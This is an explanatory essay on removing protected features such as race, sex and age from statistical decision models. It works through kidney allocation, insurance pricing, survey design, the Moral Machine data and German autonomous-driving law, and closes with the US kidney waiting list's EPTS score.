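The fit separates R's effect from postcode's by comparing members and non-members of R within the same postcode, so each postcode needs some of both. If everyone in A belonged to R and nobody in B did, any split of the penalty between the two features would fit equally well, and the method could not determine how much to remove. Real data can come close to this, in which case the estimate depends on a few unusual patients. Flexible machine-learning models make the problem worse, because they have to extrapolate when R is set to a value that rarely occurs with a patient's other features.

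The method also assumes that prejudice is a fixed deduction. Suppose the committees took off 1 point for heavy drinking, but 2 points if the drinker belonged to R. A model with a single weight for heavy drinking will set that weight between −1 and −2, and fixing R at one value for everyone afterward still leaves every heavy drinker with a penalty of more than 1 point.

Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie propose a remedy for this in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), on decisions about holding defendants before trial. The first of their two methods, "colorblinding inputs", is the fit-then-fix idea. It includes race when estimating the model and leaves out the individual's race when making the decision, as Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of "Race Blind" Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom* summarizes it. The second, "minorities as whites", estimates the weights from white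 defendants only and applies them to everyone. In the kidney example, this would mean fitting to patients outside R and giving drinking a weight of −1. Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on data from New York City and found that nearly all commonly used algorithms there included inputs correlated with race.

Using one group as the template assumes that the favored group was treated correctly. If a medical feature really does predict something different for members of R, the model will get their cases wrong.

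### Pairs, probabilities and prices

In a pairwise model, the hospital can fix R at any value, because only differences in log score affect the predictions and a term that is the same for both patients cancels. The choice of value also doesn't matter for an unemployment office that ranks claimants and works down from the top, as Kentucky does, if the model gives race a single weight. Assigning everyone the same race value then leaves their order unchanged. The choice does matter for an office with a fixed cutoff, such as a 50% chance of exhausting benefits. Fixing everyone's race at "white" would give lower predicted risks than fixing it at the average, so fewer people would exceed the cutoff.

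The figures above also depend on the model being linear. Kidney data usually consist of choices, and the Bradley-Terry model converts log scores into probabilities nonlinearly. When a patient from A is compared with an otherwise identical patient from B, there is a 63% chance that only the first belongs to R, a 3% chance that only the second does, and a 34% chance that both or neither do. Averaged over those cases, the patient from A is chosen 38.6% of the time. A model without R reproduces this with a postcode weight of −0.46, rather than the −0.48 given by the linear formula, because averaging probabilities is different from averaging scores. Including R still brings the postcode weight back to zero if the rest of the model is right.

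Because of the same curvature, when the office scores people one at a time, averaging the predictions over R gives a different result from predicting at the average value of R. Suppose a claimant with a certain work history has a 90% chance of exhausting benefits if she belongs to R and a 50% chance if she doesn't, and a quarter of claimants belong to R. Averaging the two chances, weighted by group size, gives 60%. Putting the average value of R, 0.25, into a logistic model gives 63%. In a linear model the two results would be the same.

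Insurance researchers average the predictions. Mathias Lindholm and colleagues set out the approach in 2022, in work that *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination in the insurance literature. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), a companion paper by the same group, distinguishes three prices for a customer with permitted features x and protected feature d:

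- the best-estimate price is the expected claims given both x and d
- the unawareness price is the expected claims given x alone
- the discrimination-free price takes the best-estimate price for each possible d and averages them, using the same proportions for every customer

Suppose men cost an insurer 1,000 a year on average and women 600, whatever they drive. Half the customers drive sports cars. Men make up 80% of the sports-car drivers and 20% of the rest. An insurer that ignores sex will charge sports-car drivers 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 600 = 920 and everyone else 680. Because the car makes no difference to claims, the entire gap of 240 is a charge for probably being a man. Each sex makes up half of all customers, so the discrimination-free price weights the costs of men and women equally for every customer. It comes to 800 for both kinds of car.

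Lindholm and colleagues call the overall population shares the most natural choice of proportions, but allow others. One reason to use others is that total prices may not match total expected claims. If sports cars raised men's claims much more than women's, the population shares would understate the cost of the mostly male sports-car drivers, and the insurer would collect too little overall. They also say that a causal justification for the method requires an assumption about how claims arise. Without that assumption, the method is a rule for averaging predictions.

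### Surveys, and what respondents guess

A designed survey can avoid omitted-variable bias, as the kidney exchange survey did. If the designer assigns postcode and R to the imaginary patients independently, the difference in shares in the formula above is zero. In a logistic model, leaving out an independent feature still pulls the other weights somewhat toward zero. With R as above and 40% of patients belonging to it, a weight of −2 on drinking would come out at about −1.9. But a feature with no effect keeps a weight of zero, so it doesn't become a proxy for R.

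Respondents may infer R from other features even when the questionnaire assigns those features independently of R. Suppose the survey shows postcodes but omits R, and respondents know that 70% of people in postcode A and 10% in postcode B belong to R. A respondent who would deduct 0.8 for membership of R will deduct 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for postcode A and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for postcode B. The difference of 0.48 is the bias that random assignment was supposed to prevent. Fit-then-fix can't remove it, because the respondents reacted to the postcode itself and the data contain no record of what they assumed about R. The same problem arises with old records in which officials marked down everyone from A because they expected them to belong to R.

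Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a description information equivalent if switching between them changes respondents' beliefs about the feature in question but not their beliefs about the background. That condition fails here. They expected it to fail often, because sensible readers use what they know about the world to fill in what a description leaves out.

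Their main experiment tested this on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country developing nuclear weapons that was described as a democracy to some and as a non-democracy to others. Dafoe and colleagues then asked about ten background facts from ten years earlier, such as the country's religion, wealth and trade with the United States. In the basic version, beliefs about all ten differed between the groups, each in the direction that real democracies would suggest. Telling people to consider the situation in general terms did not reduce these differences. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but left large differences on religion, race and oil reserves.

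A smaller experiment by Dafoe and colleagues is closer to the kidney case. It extended an earlier study in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. The earlier study included an assessment of the applicant as a worker, which was meant to ensure that any remaining difference reflected racial hostility and not assumptions about work ethic. Dafoe and colleagues found that the assessment evened out most of the beliefs they checked, but respondents still made different assumptions, depending on the name, about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

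A survey designer can borrow their check, which they call a placebo test, by asking respondents what race or income they pictured for each patient. If the answers change with postcode or drinking, the weight on that feature may partly reflect guesses about race or income. In the kidney exchange survey, such a question could have shown whether respondents associated "5 alcoholic drinks per day" with a particular race or income.

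Preventing the guess is harder. Dafoe and colleagues had the most success when they told respondents that chance had decided the feature. In one scenario, an assassin shot a president. Either the bullet killed him and the army took over, or it only wounded him and democracy survived. A kidney survey could say that a housing lottery had placed the patient in postcode A, so that respondents could not infer race from the postcode. But no believable lottery assigns drinking habits, and Dafoe and colleagues find it difficult to imagine one that assigns race.

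The designer could instead state each patient's race, assign it independently of the other features, and discard its weight after fitting the model. Respondents who are told a patient's race don't need to infer it from a postcode. This is the survey version of recording a feature in order to remove it, whereas the kidney exchange survey didn't show race at all. However, people may answer more guardedly when race is stated, and they can still guess at anything the description leaves out, such as income.

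### When the blind model must also produce equal results

Fit-then-fix uses group membership to train a model but not to score people. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, criticize a family of methods that does the same, which they call disparate learning processes. Unlike fit-then-fix, these methods train the model to give the groups similar results.

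A blind model can only shift results between groups through features that reveal group membership. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) uses hair length as an example. A model that must select more women but isn't given anyone's sex may favor long hair, even though it is irrelevant to the job. Long-haired men then benefit from a measure meant for women, while short-haired women don't.

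In the kidney example, suppose permitted medical features put members of R 0.30 behind everyone else on average, and the designer wants to close the gap using postcode alone. Of R's members, 87.5% live in A, compared with 25% of everyone else. A bonus of b for living in A therefore narrows the gap by 0.625b, and closing it takes a bonus of 0.48. Patients in A who don't belong to R also receive the full bonus, while members of R in postcode B receive nothing, even though they may be just as badly off medically as the rest of their group.

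Lipton and colleagues conclude that such methods indirectly bring back different treatment of the groups and, when other features partly reveal membership, discriminate among members of the same group. They also show that the methods are generally less accurate than they could be for a given degree of equality. They argue that a designer who wants equal results would do better to treat the groups differently openly, but this would often be illegal in the United States.

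Fit-then-fix avoids most of this criticism because it has a different aim. It removes the part of postcode's weight that belonged to R and adds no weight to equalize the totals, so it doesn't guarantee equal results. If members of R have worse health on average, they will still score lower after the correction, and a hospital that objects to this needs another method.

### Permission to keep the record

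The hospital needs to know R only for the patients whose cases it uses to fit the model. It doesn't need to ask the patients it scores later, because it assigns them all the same value of R. Even so, the method requires an organization to collect and keep sensitive data that it has promised not to act on.

European law now specifies fairly precisely when this is allowed. Under data protection law, organizations may process special categories of data, such as racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, only on specific grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act added a ground, which let providers of high-risk AI systems use such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

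Article 4a extends the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be sufficient. The organization must limit reuse, control and document access, keep other parties from accessing the data, record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In January 2026, while the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies asked that the processing stay strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

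Fit-then-fix seems to suit these conditions well. The hospital can delete R after fitting, because R is a constant from then on. Refitting the model next year would require collecting the data again, and the ban on access by other parties could cause difficulties for a hospital that hires an outside firm to build its model. Age and sex are not special categories, so a hospital that wants to neutralize them follows the ordinary data protection rules.

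The permission in Article 4a does not oblige anyone outside the high-risk rules to look for bias. Those rules do require providers to examine their data for bias, but the 2026 amendments postponed them for many systems, including those listed in the Act's Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

American lending law starts from the opposite assumption, that a lender who doesn't know an applicant's race can't use it. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. One exception lets lenders ask in order to test their own compliance. The largest exception is for home mortgages, where lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders. Mortgage lenders therefore have records that credit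 card companies usually lack.

Companies without records of race often estimate it from surnames and addresses, but these estimates are a poor basis for fit-then-fix. If the estimate came from postcode alone, it would be 0.7 for everyone in A and 0.1 for everyone in B, and the fit could not separate its effect from that of postcode. Surnames help only as far as they distinguish people in the same postcode.

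The company could also collect the feature with deliberate random errors, as studied in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025). In one standard scheme, each person's device reports the true group with 80% probability and the wrong one otherwise. A single report doesn't establish which group a person belongs to, but if 40% of people belong to R, about 44% of reports will name it, and an analyst who knows the error rate can calculate the true share from that figure. The errors make estimates noisier, so the company needs more data.

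In the Iowa Law Review, Prince and Schwarcz propose, among other solutions, a more direct one. Companies would have to collect and disclose data on membership in legally protected classes, and use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted features. This would make something like fit-then-fix compulsory, and would require American law to accept race as an input to the fitting. Yang and Dobbie argue that their methods satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because no defendant's score depends on his own race, either directly or through a proxy. According to Chicago Policy Review, no legal mandate forbids race as an input, but people commonly regard its use as unconstitutional.

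## The Moral Machine and the German ban on weighing personal features

Fit-then-fix works only if the forbidden feature has its own weight. The Moral Machine, the largest survey on how self-driving cars should choose between lives, presented the potential victims as characters that combine sex, age and status, such as a female executive or an old man. Those features strongly influenced people's answers, and German law forbids self-driving cars from weighing them.

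### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, 13 times per session. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

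The dilemmas varied in nine factors, six of which concerned who was in the two groups: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, fit or unfit, women or men, and people of higher or lower social status. Most dilemmas focused on one of these six. For a dilemma about sex, the program picked up to five female characters, such as an old woman and a female doctor, and put the matching male characters in the other group. It then set the other three factors at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

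For each factor, the researchers estimated an average marginal component effect. This is the share of groups with a feature that respondents spared, minus the share of groups with the opposite feature that they spared, averaged over everything else that varied. The researchers recorded each dilemma as two rows of data, one per group, marked each row 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 if not, and ran a linear regression of that mark on the feature. Because the program assigned features at random, the result doesn't depend on any theory of how people trade one feature against another.

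The effect of age was 0.49, which is the gap between how often respondents spared the younger group and how often they spared the older one. One of the two groups always survives, so the two shares add up to 1, and respondents spared the younger group about 75% of the time. Social status, estimated only by comparing homeless people with executives, had the next largest effect among the personal features, followed by fitness and then sex. Across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the effects ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for age, 0.2 to 0.5 for status, 0.05 to 0.25 for fitness and zero to 0.3 for sex.

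These numbers depend on how the website paired the groups. In an age dilemma, one side was always older than the other. The website later added a few dilemmas between similar groups, which Awad and colleagues left out of the main results. They expected that giving such dilemmas equal representation would halve the effects of the personal features. For age, respondents would spare the young group 75% of the time against an older group and 50% of the time against another young group. That averages to about 62%, so the effect would fall to about 0.25 without any change in respondents' opinions.

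The respondents had also selected themselves. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Reweighting the American respondents to match census data changed most of the estimates only slightly, but reweighting assumes that people who visited the site judge much like demographically similar people who didn't.

Respondents in countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters less equally. Awad and colleagues suggest that regular encounters with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, and note that wealthier people may be overrepresented in the samples from unequal countries. Either way, a car that learned its values from these answers would protect poor people least where they are already worst off.

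### What German law forbids

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed rules for automated cars. In Awad and colleagues' summary, the ninth rule is that "any distinction based on personal features, such as age, should be prohibited". The rule leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

Germany then legislated. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) is the government's bill for what became the Autonomous Driving Act, which a later Deutscher Bundestag document dates to 12 July 2021. The bill covers cars that drive without a driver in approved areas. Each car needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

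- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it has to damage one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance, and human life ranks highest.
- If it has to endanger one human life or another, it must provide for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale", which means no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics.

The clause doesn't define personal characteristics. Age and sex clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether crossing on a red light does, because it is an action. Sitting inside the car describes a person's location, but passengers in early self-driving cars will probably be richer than the average pedestrian, so a weight on being a passenger could act as a proxy for wealth.

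The clause also leaves open whether saving two lives takes priority over saving one. The duty to reduce harm suggests that it does, and counting people does not involve their personal characteristics.

The case is harder when age predicts harm. If a frail old man is more likely to die in a collision than a young one, a car that minimizes expected deaths will steer toward the young man. This may be an unlawful use of age or a lawful attempt to reduce harm. The clause also doesn't specify what the car should do when one person will die either way. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, a legal review of the Act, found it unclear in places and expected it to need further regulation.

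### From clicks to a decision procedure

The Moral Machine's creators built it to study people, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used its data to automate ethical decisions. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters.

Their procedure has four steps. The first is to collect the comparisons, and the second is to fit a separate model to each voter's answers. Each possible outcome a has an average utility μ_a for that voter, which is a weighted sum of the outcome's features. The voter's utility on any occasion is that average plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance ½. The probability that the voter prefers a to b is then

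P(a over b) = Φ(μ_a − μ_b)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of Bradley-Terry with a slightly different curve.

The third step merges the million or so individual models into one that approximates everybody's preferences. When the models are weighted sums, the simplest way is to average the voters' weights. In the fourth step, when a car faces an actual dilemma, the merged model predicts how voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

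Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in this model, even though voting rules often disagree. The outcome with the highest average utility wins, or at least ties, under any rule that treats voters alike, treats outcomes alike and never penalizes an outcome for gaining support. Familiar rules such as plurality voting and the Borda count meet these conditions. The car can therefore skip the vote and choose the outcome with the highest average utility.

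This makes the procedure fast, but it also turns slight preferences into fixed rules. If the merged model scores saving the woman 0.05 higher than the alternative, it predicts that 52% of voters would save her (Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52), but the car will save her every time. Shrinking a forbidden weight is therefore not enough to keep it from deciding the outcome, as in the kidney exchange, where only the ranking of patients mattered.

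Noothigattu and colleagues give the law priority over voters' preferences. The car uses the merged model of those preferences only if no technical solution avoids the dilemma and no legal constraint settles it. This works for laws that require a specific action, such as staying in lane. The German clause instead prohibits a reason for choosing, without specifying whom to save. Checking it before using the merged model therefore doesn't settle the choice, and the car still saves the child because she is young. To comply, the designer has to remove age from the model itself.

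The follow-up study *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model per country and keeps the models separate. The countries then vote under rules meant to treat them fairly over a long series of decisions. A designer who adopts this system has to remove the forbidden weights from every country's model. Otherwise, a country with a strong preference for saving women could still decide some cases on that ground.

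### One weight for every human being

In the kidney survey, the designer could remove drinking by changing one number. A model of the Moral Machine data could instead give each type of character its own weight. The website has 20 characters: a dog, a cat and 18 humans, among them a girl, an old man, a large woman, a male athlete, a female executive and a homeless person. No weight would represent sex or age alone. The female executive's weight, for example, would reflect her sex, job and apparent age together.

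A designer who split each character's weight into parts for sex, age, fitness and status would have to assume how some of these features interact. The cast has no old executives and no homeless children, and the homeless person and the criminal have no stated sex, so the designer can't tell from the data whether, for example, status matters as much for an old person as for a young one.

The German clause makes this unnecessary, because it bars all personal characteristics together. The 18 human characters can share one weight, so that every death counts the same, though someone still has to decide whether the pregnant woman counts as one life or two. Choosing the size of that shared weight is difficult, because the model also has weights for other things, such as staying on course.

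Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fitted model assigns a penalty of 1.2 to a child's death, 0.8 to an adult's and 0.4 to an old person's, and gives a bonus of 0.7 for staying on course. Staying on course will kill two people and swerving will kill one. If every death carries the same penalty, the car should swerve only if that penalty is above 0.7, because swerving saves one extra life but forfeits the bonus.

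The plain average of the three weights is 0.8, so the car swerves and one person dies. The designer might instead weight the average by who is actually at risk on local roads. If that is 10% children, 50% adults and 40% old people, the common weight is

0.1 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.68

and the car stays on course and kills two. Using the highest weight, on the ground that nobody's life should count for less than a child's, would make the car swerve again. All three cars ignore age when they choose between people, and all three comply with the ban. They differ in how readily they swerve to save an extra life, and the survey respondents never answered that question for people of unspecified age.

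Refitting the model with a simple count of humans would give every person the same weight, but that weight would depend on which characters the website's designers had decided to draw. In the dilemmas about age, sex, fitness and status, both sides had the same number of people, so the count cancels and those answers can't be used to estimate the weight. The estimate has to come from the other dilemmas, where the website drew all 18 human characters, including three children and two old people, equally often.

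A common weight also changes what decides the remaining cases. When equal numbers of pedestrians are in danger and there are no traffic lights, the only difference left in the model is that one group dies if the car stays on course and the other if it swerves. The preference for staying on course therefore settles every such case, although its effect in the survey was 0.06, the smallest of the nine.

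### The missing option

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group to save. They couldn't ask the car to ignore age or sex, much as participants in the forced version of the kidney survey couldn't ask for a coin flip. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether the forced choice had produced some of the visitors' apparent preferences.

Their first study surveyed 2,352 people in American and British samples that roughly matched the two populations. Each question dealt with one feature, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. One randomly assigned group could choose only between those two answers, and its results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other group could also choose to treat both lives equally. On the question about men and women, 87.7% of the first group saved the women, while 97.9% of the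 second group chose equal treatment.

The third answer may have been attractive partly because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray changed it to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still chose it for sex, fitness and status, but for lawfulness, 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die, over the one that also considered personal features.

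Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might well have shown a racial bias, but that would not mean people want cars on the road that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray argue that the same holds for sex, age and class.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's researchers argue that respondents could have ignored age, because every dilemma also varied something else. Someone who thought cars should ignore age could have decided by the traffic lights or by whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero.

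This assumes that people who want a car to ignore a feature will ignore it themselves when they have to pick a victim. Bigman and Gray's first study suggests otherwise. Most people who had to choose saved the women, yet almost nobody who was given a third option wanted sex to count. Many people probably use sex as a tiebreaker when forced to choose, but would prefer that the car didn't.

Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of the third answer. They argue that a car that treats children and old people equally could just as accurately be described as killing them indiscriminately, and that fewer people would choose an answer worded that way. They point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions when Bigman and Gray reworded the answer for their second study.

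Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The data cover 585,531 people who moved at least one slider. For age, most favored the young. For sex, fitness and status, the most common position was the midpoint, although the same visitors' earlier choices had favored people of higher status. Awad and colleagues accept that those choices may reflect an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

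The sliders are imperfect evidence, because each one started at an estimate based on the visitor's own forced choices, and some people may have left it there. On one slider, only about a third of visitors changed the setting, but the pattern was similar among those who did. In both teams' data, then, the most common explicit wish on sex, fitness and status is for equal treatment, though the results still differ on age.

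### Impartiality needs a decision rule

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what people want is better described as impartiality than as equal treatment. They take the term from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who calls a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. Impartiality therefore only rules out reasons. Like equal treatment, it does not determine where a car should steer, so the car needs a further rule.

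Suppose a woman is in the car's path and the only way to save her is to swerve into a man. A car that always stays on course will kill her. That is impartial, because her sex plays no part, but it doesn't give the two people an equal chance of surviving. Choosing at random does. Always swerving right and alternating between staying on course and swerving are also impartial.

Some cases call for two rules. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule of always staying on course would kill both, and a random choice among the three options might too. Paulo and colleagues suggest first keeping only the options that save the most lives and then choosing between them at random.

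They tested three of these rules on 102 people recruited online. Each participant judged three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times. Participants could choose which person to kill or give an impartial answer, which was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate. Participants chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it was to stay on course, 67% when it was to choose at random and 61% when it was to alternate.

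The dilemma mattered more than the rule. Combined with the earlier results, the shares choosing an impartial answer were:

| Feature | Bigman and Gray, second study | Most common slider position | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.6% | Equal | 89.5% |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Equal | Not tested |
| Status | 84.7% | Equal | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | In favor of the young | 41.2% |

In Bigman and Gray's first study, 77.3% wanted young and old treated equally. Support for ignoring age fell as the answer option became more concrete, from equal treatment to ignoring age and then to a specific rule under which a child may die. Paulo and colleagues think the wording may explain the difference, though they caution that the studies are hard to compare. Their own study was also small. Still, the preference for saving the young appeared under three different ways of offering an alternative,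 so it is probably not just a product of the Moral Machine's format. On age, the German clause may well overrule what many people want even when they are offered an alternative.

The popular preference for staying on course fits the German clause well, because a car that stays on course needs no information about anyone. This rule can still have unequal results. If old people take longer to cross the road, they will be in the car's path more often, and the car will kill more of them even though the rule doesn't mention age.

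### Whether to use the answers at all

One human-rights objection is that such surveys should have no role in this kind of programming. Bigman and Gray point out that the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights both enshrine equal treatment. Such rights are supposed to protect people from what a majority would like to do to them. On this view, a homeless man has the same claim to protection as an executive even if millions of strangers chose to save the executive, so there is no reason to count their choices. Paulo and colleagues cite several writers, including Sven Nyholm and John Harris, who question whether the public's preferences should inform the programming.

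Awad and colleagues reply that the data can inform policymakers without obliging them to follow public opinion on saving children, let alone on saving executives. They say they are not claiming that some people are worth more than others. They argue on practical grounds that a government that bars cars from considering age will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices a child. If people find the rules unacceptable, they may also refuse to buy the cars, which could lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers.

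A regulator who let cars favor the young might also face a backlash the first time a car killed an older person because of that rule. According to Paulo and colleagues, Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people are outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, even when the cars spare the group those people would have favored.

The reply also defends the survey better than it defends automated voting. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, the survey answers are binding, because they determine the victim whenever the law has not. Noothigattu and colleagues justify this by arguing that nobody has found the true principles of ethics, so a machine has to rely on an approximation that society agrees on. In Germany, both the merged model and the 2021 Act could serve as that approximation, but they conflict on age.

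## The US kidney waiting list: age and race in the allocation formula

German law bars self-driving cars from using anyone's age in their decisions. American law allows the people who run the kidney waiting list to use age, but only as a measure of something medical. Because of that limit, they had to abandon one plan for using age and write another. They have also removed race from two formulas, one of which had denied thousands of black patients credit for a year or more of waiting time.

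The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), a government-chartered body, decides the order in which patients receive offers of kidneys from deceased donors. Its committees draft the rules and collect public comments, and its board votes on the rules. The Health Resources and Services Administration, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees the OPTN.

### The laws that bind the list

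*Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson 2013) sets out most of the relevant law. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 requires a system that allocates organs equitably "according to established medical criteria". HHS regulations add that allocation must seek the best use of donated organs, avoid wasting them, avoid futile transplants and promote patients' access. Transplant hospitals take federal money, so Title VI governs their use of race and the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 governs their use of age. The Constitution gives older patients little extra protection, because the Supreme Court does not require judges to give special scrutiny to rules that distinguish by age.

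These rules also restrict the use of geography. Kidneys used to go first to patients in the donor's local service area and then to those in its region. OPTN (2019) concluded that these boundaries might conflict with HHS's regulations and proposed replacing them with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Distance still affects a patient's priority, but the same distance now has the same effect for every patient.

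### The plan to match by age

Before 2014, waiting time largely decided who got a kidney. Young patients often received kidneys from old donors, outlived the organs and rejoined the list, while some kidneys that could have worked for decades went to patients with only a few years to live. The OPTN's board ordered a review in 2003.

The kidney committee first considered ranking patients by the years of life each would gain from a particular kidney. According to OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), it dropped this idea because a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, and because hospitals feared they could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date.

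In February 2011 the committee published a simpler proposal that would give patients within 15 years of the donor's age priority for 80% of kidneys. A score for expected survival would guide the allocation of the other 20%.

Age matching lasted about six months. Government officials advised that age could serve as a proxy for medical facts but that the 15-year band looked arbitrary. Clinically, a patient 16 years from the donor's age differs little from one 14 years away. Eidelson attributes the objection to HHS's civil rights office, but John Friedewald, who chaired the committee, told KFF Health News that it came from the Department of Justice. The committee dropped the band and kept the survival score. The board approved the new system in June 2013 and expected to apply it from the end of 2014, according to Formica's *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (2013).

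It isn't clear how many years of life this change gave up. UNOS (2012), the contractor that ran the network, projected a gain of 14,044 life years with age matching and 8,380 with the plan that replaced it. But an earlier simulation, which Friedewald (2011) showed the board in *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update*, ranked age matching lower, at 15,223 extra years compared with 18,540 under a plan that matched only the top fifth of kidneys and patients. The simulation's two columns seem to use different baselines, so it is weak evidence too.

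### The survival score

The score that survived is the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score, or EPTS. It has four inputs: age, diabetes, years on dialysis and any earlier organ transplant. Analysts fitted it to the survival times of past kidney recipients. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the formula, which is easier to read as two sets of weights:

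| Input | Without diabetes | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0 | 1.262 |
| Each year of age over 25 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Any earlier organ transplant | 0.398 | 0.161 |
| Natural log of (years on dialysis + 1) | 0.315 | 0.216 |
| Not yet on dialysis | 0.130 | −0.218 |

A higher total means a shorter expected life. The OPTN converts it to a percentile among adults on the list, and patients at 20% or below get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. It does not use the score to allocate the rest. Within each of the two groups, it ranks patients by points, which come mostly from waiting time.

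Two of the guide's examples show that younger patients do not always get priority. A 52-year-old with no diabetes, dialysis or earlier transplant has a total of 1.44, which was the 18th percentile on the table for the end of 2023, so he gets priority. A 22-year-old with diabetes, nearly seven years of dialysis and earlier transplants has a total of 1.87, at the 32nd percentile, and does not get priority.

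Past a certain age, though, no other factor can compensate. A 65-year-old without diabetes or an earlier transplant who is only just starting dialysis has the best possible total for that age, 0.047 × 40 = 1.88, which is already worse than the 22-year-old's. On that table, then, nobody aged 65 or over could get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, however healthy, so the formula had an unstated age limit even though the OPTN had given up an explicit age band.

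The score also predicts survival only fairly roughly. Its c-statistic is 0.69, which means it has roughly a 69% chance of correctly picking which of two recipients will live longer, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with every available factor reaches only about 0.72. The OPTN says it uses the score only to form two broad groups because the score separates patients at opposite extremes better than similar ones. But any cutoff puts some nearly identical patients in different groups.

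The new system counts the time patients spent on dialysis before joining the list as waiting time. The OPTN expected this to help minority patients in particular, who often join late because they have not had enough information about transplants. But those years also raise a patient's survival score. For a patient without diabetes, five years of dialysis add as much as 12 years of age, so someone referred late can be credited with waiting time and still drop out of the top fifth.

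### Why the predictor passed

The Age Discrimination Act has wide exceptions. One allows reasonable factors other than age, which doesn't cover a score that includes age. Another permits age limits set by a statute, but the transplant statute sets none. The survival score therefore depends on a third exception, for programs that reasonably use age as a factor necessary to their normal operation or to an objective stated in a statute.

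Under HHS's regulations, this exception applies only if age is a reasonable measure of some other characteristic that the program needs and cannot practically measure directly. An HHS representative told the committee that age in the survival score was acceptable because it is "a suitable proxy for variables such as cardiovascular disease", which the OPTN's records lacked. The kidney interviews showed that many members of the public reason similarly, treating age as a stand-in for life expectancy.

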